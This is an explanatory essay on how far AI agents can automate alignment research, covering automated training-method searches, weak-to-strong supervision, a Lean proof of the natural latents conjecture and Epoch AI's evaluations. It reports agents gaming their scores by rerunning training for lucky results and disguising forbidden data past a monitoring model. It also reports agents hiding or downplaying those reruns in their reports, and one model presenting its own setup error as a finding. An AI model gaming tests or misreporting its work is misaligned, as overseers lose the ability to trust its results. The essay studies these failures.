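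In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader task. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with users' false beliefs and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five public tests.

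A method's score on each test is the percentage by which it closes the gap between the original model and a perfect result. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these scores. A method that scores 40% on one test and 10% on another has a geometric mean of √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. If it scores zero on either test, the mean is zero, so an agent cannot succeed by exploiting a single test.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a hidden test. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they reduced the bad behaviour in free-form conversations with an auditing model. Optimizing for only one test, rather than several, did not produce a method that generalized.

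Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. On all seven failures for which people proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

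To limit side effects, the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its samples were so small that it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitoring model had to approve their code before training. Even so, a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent repeated the same training run, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it disguised forbidden training data as something general. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts.

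In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is weaker evidence than the hidden tests, because the agent was optimizing the score on that same audit.

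The paper version of the study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The restriction to well-characterized failures matters because agents have nothing to optimize until somebody has recognized a failure and built tests for it.

Agents may discover little even with a score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and had to improve on a strong baseline. The better agent achieved about 15% of the gain from the paper's technique, after an adjustment for its slower training, and seems to have copied older methods. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs to benefit from random variation. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely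 to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out. The stronger baseline may partly explain why these agents did so much worse than the ones working on weak-to-strong supervision.

### Natural latents: a theorem without a score

Other parts of alignment theory consist of definitions and theorems. Logical induction, for example, is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its central theorem, proved in 2016, is that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount. ARC's work on heuristic estimators, which predict the result of a computation without running it many times, has led to a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to *Low probability estimation*, the conjecture is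 that anything that can be estimated by random sampling can be estimated at least as well by analysing the structure of the computation. ARC's evidence is mainly a list of cases where this seems true and the lack of a convincing counterexample.

The clearest case of AI settling a question of this kind concerns natural latents, a theory developed by John Wentworth and David Lorell. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* introduces the problem with two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a series of numbers. Alice thinks of the numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a complicated neural network. It isn't obvious that anything in Bob's network corresponds to Alice's idea of the die's bias. A similar question arises when people ask whether an AI system shares their concepts.

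Suppose the data come in two parts, X and Y, such as the first and second thousand rolls of a die. A latent is a quantity that helps explain the data, and it is natural if it approximately meets two conditions. First, once one knows the latent, X gives no further information about Y. Second, either part alone gives as much information about the latent as both together. The bias of the die meets both conditions, because it explains everything the two sets of rolls have in common, and a thousand rolls are enough to estimate it well.

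A stochastic latent may include some randomness of its own. A deterministic latent is a definite function of the data that one can work out almost exactly from either part, such as the bias rounded to the nearest tenth. Deterministic latents give clearer guarantees that two people's concepts match, according to *Natural Latents*. The conjecture is that whenever a stochastic natural latent Λ exists, there is also a deterministic one, Γ, that is at most C times as inaccurate:

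I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)].

H stands for uncertainty, I for shared information, and the vertical bar for "given". Each side is a latent's total deviation from the two conditions.

In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof with C = 9, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that one step was invalid. They then failed to prove the conjecture themselves. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* suggests that an automated theorem prover might succeed within a year or two.

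In 2026 Lorell obtained a Lean proof with C = 1,771 after about a month of work with leading language models. Another researcher had already written a separate formal statement of the conjecture without using AI, and needed only a little extra code to derive it from Lorell's proof. This makes it much less likely that the models had proved something other than the intended conjecture.

Until somebody proved the conjecture, there was no way to measure partial progress on it, but afterwards every smaller value of the constant C was a measurable improvement. Other people working with language models lowered C to 698, 517, 96 and then below 7, and a computer calculation produced an example for which C has to be greater than 2.

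AI also refuted a stronger version, in which Γ would have to explain at least as much of the link between X and Y as Λ does, with the remaining errors at most C times as large. Claude Opus 5 gave a counterexample with two random bits that usually agree. Let Λ reveal the first bit 1% of the time and otherwise reveal nothing. This explains 1% of the link between the bits, with 1% of the error that comes from always revealing the first bit. A deterministic latent that explains any of the link must have at least the full error, which is 100 times that of Λ. This ratio grows without limit as Λ reveals the bit less often, so no constant C is enough.

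These results are progress on a precise question, but their value to alignment is less certain. Lorell considered the first proof too ugly to write out for people, and he hopes that a proof with a nearly optimal constant will explain why the theorem is true. One contributor said the problem was not especially important to the wider research programme, despite all the computing they had used on it.

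### Problems without an agreed statement

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the footage looks normal, though the AI may know the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train the AI to answer truthfully when people ask whether the diamond is still there.

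People training an AI can reward correct answers only in cases they can check. In those cases, an AI that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Both therefore earn the same reward, although their answers differ when a theft fools the camera.

In the worst case, the AI's internal concepts may be nothing like ours, and then it is unclear what it means for the AI to "know" where the diamond is. Researchers can reject a proposal by describing a situation in which it would fail. But they have not agreed on a condition that a successful method must meet, so they have nothing to give a search program or state in Lean.

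An account of human values has the same difficulty. It could describe what people choose now, or what they would choose if they had more information and more time to think. People who disagree about which it should describe would accept different answers, and no experiment can settle the disagreement.

The table applies the features that mattered most for the mathematical successes to these examples:

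| Problem | Exact check | Partial credit | One object settles the claim | Score or statement matches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages in random networks | nearly | yes | only for a contest record | partly |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | only with known labels | yes | no | partly |
| Ten alignment failures | approximate | yes | no | partly |
| Natural latents conjecture | yes, for a complete proof | only after the first proof | only if false | mostly |
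| Eliciting latent knowledge in the worst case | no | no | no | no agreed statement |
| Account of human values | no | no | no | no agreed statement |

Short descriptions, one of the remaining features, are common because a training method usually fits on a page. A skeleton seems less useful than in mathematics, at least for the weak-to-strong agents. The amount of earlier search varies within each group. For example, there is a large literature on jailbreaks, but only a few people had worked on the natural latents conjecture.

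The biggest difference from cap sets is that finding one object with a high score does not settle the claim, even for the alignment problems that have a score. A cap set of 512 points will always be a cap set, but a training method that makes today's models more honest may fail on a future model that is better at recognizing tests, and no score on today's models can rule this out.

### Are good answers easier to recognize than to produce?

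If people could reliably recognize good alignment research, they could have AI systems produce large amounts of research and keep only what was sound. Christiano has long argued that checking research is usually much easier than doing it. In mathematics, for example, a proof that took years to find may take days to check.

Wentworth argued in 2022 that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. For instance, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Products and research can present a similar problem, because people check for the flaws they know about and may never notice the others.

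One reply is that people can require more than an answer, such as a program with an easily checked proof that it stops. They can also ask other AI systems to look for errors. But this approach works best when everyone agrees on what would count as a proof, and problems such as eliciting latent knowledge lack that agreement. AI critics may also share the blind spots of the systems they check.

In *The Plan*, his 2025 research update, Wentworth expects human understanding to be the main bottleneck even if AI does much of the work, because people will need it to tell real progress from "slop", work that looks plausible but is worthless. He therefore plans to keep working on foundations until very late.

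Christiano's recent position is closer to this than the original dispute suggests. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that conceptual research by AI systems may remain slop, and that people may struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them. He concludes that researchers should do some of the thinking now. ARC's own plan depends on a similar comparison of difficulty, since it assumes that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than producing it through training. Christiano thinks this assumption is more likely false than true, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%.

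The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in his 2025 writing on automating alignment research. He divides the research into work that aims to raise a numerical score, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work. In his view, researchers could automate the first two, where mistakes are easier to catch, and use the results to make AI systems more trustworthy at the third. For example, they could test ways of supervising AI on questions whose answers they already know. Wen and colleagues similarly expect that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people hand AI problems that have no score.

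The main objection is that a method of supervision that works on questions people can check may fail on questions they can't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes tests that come closer to real research. One gives agents the notes and code from a finished project and compares how well they and people continue it. Another asks non-experts to solve research problems with the help of agents. It uses problems that experts solved only after the models' training data ended, so the answers are known but neither the agents nor the non-experts have seen them.

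The same paper proposes testing whether agents combine related evidence correctly. Suppose ten safety checks each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the checks are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same flaws. An agent that treats related checks as independent could report near certainty that they would catch the flaw when the real risk of missing it is 10%.

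The experiments so far give some support to both sides. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them, but they had a score to judge the ideas by. The flawed proof about natural latents convinced its authors, and two other researchers found the error only by working through the proof carefully. In the experiment by Owen and Bye, people had to check every result because the agents' reports were misleading.

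### Models on Epoch AI's own research

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are better evidence about research that has no automatic score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 version, which used 11 tasks such as planning research, writing short reports and analysing data centres. Each model received about as much background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no human help. People graded the work by the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff.

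Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met about 65% of the requirements. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

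In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities.

The graders at Epoch AI could see what was wrong with the models' work, which supports Christiano's view, but they were grading familiar kinds of work in a field they know well. Few people have comparable experience with eliciting latent knowledge, and nobody has a finished solution to compare an answer with.

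The test is limited evidence about alignment theory because it covers only a few tasks, mostly about trends in AI, and allows a single attempt without feedback, unlike the long searches that produced the mathematical results. The results may also soon be out of date. Epoch AI has already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try.

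### Turning a vague problem into a precise one

Researchers already turn vague alignment problems into ones with measurable scores. Weak-to-strong supervision replaces the question of how people can supervise more capable systems with an experiment on two language models. ARC starts from the question of whether a system would ever undermine human control, but for now it studies the average outputs of random networks. Each simplification makes progress easier to measure, but the score then measures something further from the original question. ARC hopes to add the missing parts back one at a time.

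MASK, one of the tests that Chen and colleagues used for deception, first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. A model that contradicts its earlier answer counts as lying. But if a model gave the same false answer both times, that answer would count as its honest belief. MASK can therefore help reduce ordinary lying, but it leaves out the hardest case of eliciting latent knowledge, in which the AI never reveals what it knows.

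A precise statement can be useful even when it is wrong, if people treat it as a draft. The counterexample to the stronger natural latents conjecture showed that a random latent can mix two options in a way a deterministic one cannot, and researchers then looked for weaker versions that avoid this problem. ARC's more precise approach also makes failure easier to see. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet is wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

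The danger is greater if people act on a result before noticing that it answers the wrong question. Lean can check a proof that a system meets a formal definition of honesty, but not whether the definition covers every kind of dishonesty that matters. When AlphaEvolve exploited a faulty evaluator for triangles in graphs, the mathematicians noticed because its score was better than a proven optimum. No proven optimum exists for eliciting latent knowledge or describing human values, so a similar mistake could go unnoticed, and a developer might release an unsafe system because it had passed the test.
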